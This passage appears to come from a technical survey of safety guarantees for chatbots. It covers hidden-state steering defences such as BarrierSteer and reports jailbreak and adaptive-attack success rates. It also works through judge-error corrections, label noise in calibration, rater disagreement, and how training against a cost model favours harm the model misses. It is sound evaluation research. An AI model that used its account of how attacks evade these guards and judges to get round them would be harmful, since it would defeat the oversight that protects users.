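Other researchers constrain the language model's hidden states. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) use the hidden states of texts labelled safe and unsafe to learn a set of flat boundaries that enclose the safe ones. Their system, SaP, moves the model's hidden state back inside these boundaries whenever it crosses them.

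*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaced the flat boundaries with curved ones and borrowed a rule from control engineering. A small network computes a value b that is positive for states it classifies as safe and negative for the others. Under the rule, b can fall by at most a fixed share of its current value at each token. If b is 0.5 and the share is 1%, b can fall by at most 0.005. If the chatbot's next step would lower b by 0.2, the system, BarrierSteer, adds the smallest correction that cancels the excess 0.195.

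Under this rule, a state that starts inside the boundary never crosses it, and one that starts outside moves back gradually. At a share of 1%, the rule requires b to halve its distance from zero about every 69 tokens, so a short harmful reply could end before the state gets near the boundary. The theorem is also local. It treats the hidden state's path as smooth over one step, although in a language model the state jumps from token to token.

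Tran and colleagues tested the system on 80 kinds of harmful request that were not in its training data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The nine known attack methods also supplied training examples, unlike the adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that succeed against the defended model.

| Model | Known attacks, no defence | Known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
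|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

These are strong results against known attacks. SaP, trained on the same data, let 23.9% of them through on Ministral-8B. But on Gemma-2-9B, more than half of the adaptive attacks still worked, even though the theorem applies to that model too. The most likely explanation is that the attacker found harmful replies whose hidden states lie on the safe side of the learned boundary, or prompts for which the local approximation fails.

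The paper states that its guarantee holds only if the learned boundaries capture the intended safety property. According to its conclusion, the guarantees cover internal representations and are not "strict worst-case guarantees for generated text". Another learned model, the HarmBench classifier, determined whether an attack had succeeded.

The training labels were also rough, because the researchers copied each reply's single label to every token. A 200-token reply with one harmful sentence therefore supplies 200 "unsafe" examples, including the hidden state after a polite opening.

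### Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

If someone has measured how often a judge is wrong, simple algebra can correct a rate that the judge reports. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful replies that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. Write r for the true rate of harm and q for the share of replies flagged. Flags come either from harmful replies that the judge catches or from harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

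q = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives:

r = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge flags 3% of released replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate of harmful replies is (0.03 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 1.1%. Among 10,000 replies, about 114 are harmful. The judge flags about 102 of these and about 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false.

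Correcting for the judge's errors can also raise the estimated harm rate. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and no false positives flags 0.35% of replies, the true rate is 0.0035/0.70, or 0.5%. An operator with a limit of 0.4% would wrongly conclude from the uncorrected rate that the system passed.

When harm is rare, nearly everything depends on the specificity. In the example with 3% flagged:

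| Specificity | Corrected rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.2% |
| 0.98 | 1.1% |
| 0.97 | 0% |

Measuring the specificity on 1,000 harmless replies would give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which becomes 0.5 points in the corrected rate. The 95% range for the true rate would run from roughly 0.2% to 2.1%, even if q and the sensitivity were known exactly. ProbGuard's judge would flag 5.8% of replies from a harmless chatbot, which is its false-alarm rate, and 6.2% of replies from a chatbot with a harm rate of 0.5%.

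A judge with no false alarms is much easier to work with. The zero-failure rule required 598 clean replies to support a limit of 0.5%. If the judge catches only 70% of harm, the operator needs the flagged rate to be below 0.35%, which takes 855 replies without a flag. The 257 extra replies are easy to score because a machine does the scoring.

The formula also requires the judge's sensitivity on the replies it is judging. Researchers usually measure sensitivity on benchmarks of ordinary harmful text, but here the judge scores only replies that the guard released. Suppose a guard blocks 90% of harmful drafts, and a judge built in a similar way catches 95% of those blocked and 45% of those released, for an overall sensitivity of 0.90. If 0.5% of released replies are harmful, the judge flags 0.225%, and correcting with 0.90 gives an estimate of 0.25%, half the true rate. The guard's and judge's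 errors are especially likely to overlap when the judge also supplied the guard's training labels, as in the language test by Kim and colleagues.

### Calibration with wrong labels

Conformal methods assume that the calibration labels are right. The effect of wrong labels depends on which way they are wrong.

In the earlier example, the margin was the 95th of 99 ranked differences between reviewers' grades and harm scores. If reviewers grade sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the differences usually spread out and the margin is wider than necessary. This is safe, but it rejects more harmless drafts. If reviewers consistently grade 0.1 too low, the margin is 0.1 too small and the guarantee fails without warning.

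Suppose labels are yes-or-no and at most a share η of them are wrong. If a check breaks the limit according to the recorded labels with probability at most α, it breaks the limit according to the true labels with probability at most α + η. With a risk level of 0.5% and 1% of labels wrong, the operator can guarantee only that this probability is at most 1.5%. When the target is this strict, the label error rate alone exceeds it.

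Controlling the miss rate requires a calibration set of only harmful drafts, but a judge that fails to recognize some harmful drafts will leave them out. Suppose the judge recognizes 80 of 100 harmful drafts, and the operator sets the guard's threshold so that it misses 5% of those 80. The other 20 are probably subtle, and the guard might miss 60% of them. The true miss rate would then be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%, or 16%.

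False alarms have the opposite effect. In the running example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would label as harmful 1,800 of the 2,000 harmful drafts and 1,960 of the 98,000 harmless ones, so more than half of the "harmful" calibration set would be harmless. To let through at most 10% of that set, the check would have to block at least 81% of the harmless drafts in it. If those drafts are typical of harmless drafts in general, the check would block about 81% of all harmless traffic, which would make the chatbot close to useless even though the guarantee would hold for the recorded labels.

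The usual remedy is to have people check the labels that matter most. Reviewing the 3,760 drafts labelled harmful would remove the false alarms, but finding the 200 harmful drafts among the other 96,240 would take much more work.

### When raters disagree about what counts as harm

The correction for a judge's errors assumes that each reply has one right label. Some disagreements about labels come from carelessness, and a second look settles them. Others remain because people want different rules. The 6% of benchmark labels that each of Hu's AI models rejected may include both kinds of disagreement. That share is 12 times a 0.5% target.

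An operator with several raters has to choose how to combine their ratings. Suppose five people rate each of 1,000 released replies. Nobody objects to 990 of them, one person objects to each of 6, two object to each of 3, and four object to the last.

| Rule for counting harm | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| A majority objects | 0.10% |
| Average share of raters who object | 0.32% |
| Anyone objects | 1.00% |

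The system meets a 0.5% limit under two of the rules and fails it under the third. More data can't settle which rule is right, because that is a policy choice.

Majority voting can also hide a small group's objections. Suppose a tenth of raters belong to a community that recognizes a phrase as a threat, and nobody else sees anything wrong with it. In a random panel of five, the chance that at least three members come from that community is 0.9%. The majority label would be "harmless" more than 99% of the time, and a guarantee based on those labels would still hold if the model kept producing the threat.

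Models that learn harm scores from comparisons hide disagreement among raters about what counts as harmful. If 60% of raters call reply A more harmful than reply B, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model learns the same difference whether every rater found the choice difficult or two groups were certain of opposite answers. An operator could keep the individual ratings and report the harm rate for each group of raters, which would at least show whose definition of harm the guarantee uses.

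### Is a guarantee about a cost model still useful?

A defender of these methods could argue that every measurement relies on an instrument, and that a waste-water inspector never sees the true concentration of mercury either. Everyone can use the same published harm model, outsiders can study its faults, and it can score a million replies overnight. On this view, researchers should guarantee what they can define while others work on improving the definition.

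Cost-model scores are persuasive evidence for comparing systems. The cost model scored HC-RLHF as safer than Safe RLHF, and GPT-4's evaluations tended to agree. A company with 40 candidate settings could use a cost model to discard most of them and have human reviewers check the rest.

It is much less persuasive as a route to a claim about true harm. The two are connected by an inequality:

share of replies that are harmful ≤ share that the cost model flags + share that are harmful but not flagged

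Suppose a method guarantees that the cost model flags at most 0.1% of replies, and the operator wants true harm below 0.5%. The operator then has to show that unflagged harm is below 0.4%, which only human labelling can do. At 95% confidence, this takes 748 labelled replies with no unflagged harm among them. Ignoring the cost model and testing directly for harm below 0.5% takes 598 labelled replies with no harm among them, so the relative guarantee saves no human labels in this case.

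If the share of unflagged harm stayed the same from one version of the chatbot to the next, the operator could save labels by paying for the human audit once and relying on the cost model afterwards. This might be reasonable after a small change unrelated to the cost model, but not after training against it, because that training favours harmful replies that the cost model fails to flag, as with the over-optimized reward models described earlier.

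The comparison with the inspector also fails here. A laboratory can test its instrument on samples with a known amount of mercury, and the waste water doesn't adapt to the instrument. HC-RLHF and the language test by Kim and colleagues each used a single cost model both to train the chatbot and to judge it. A second judge would be a fairer test if it played no part in training or filtering and didn't learn from the same labels.
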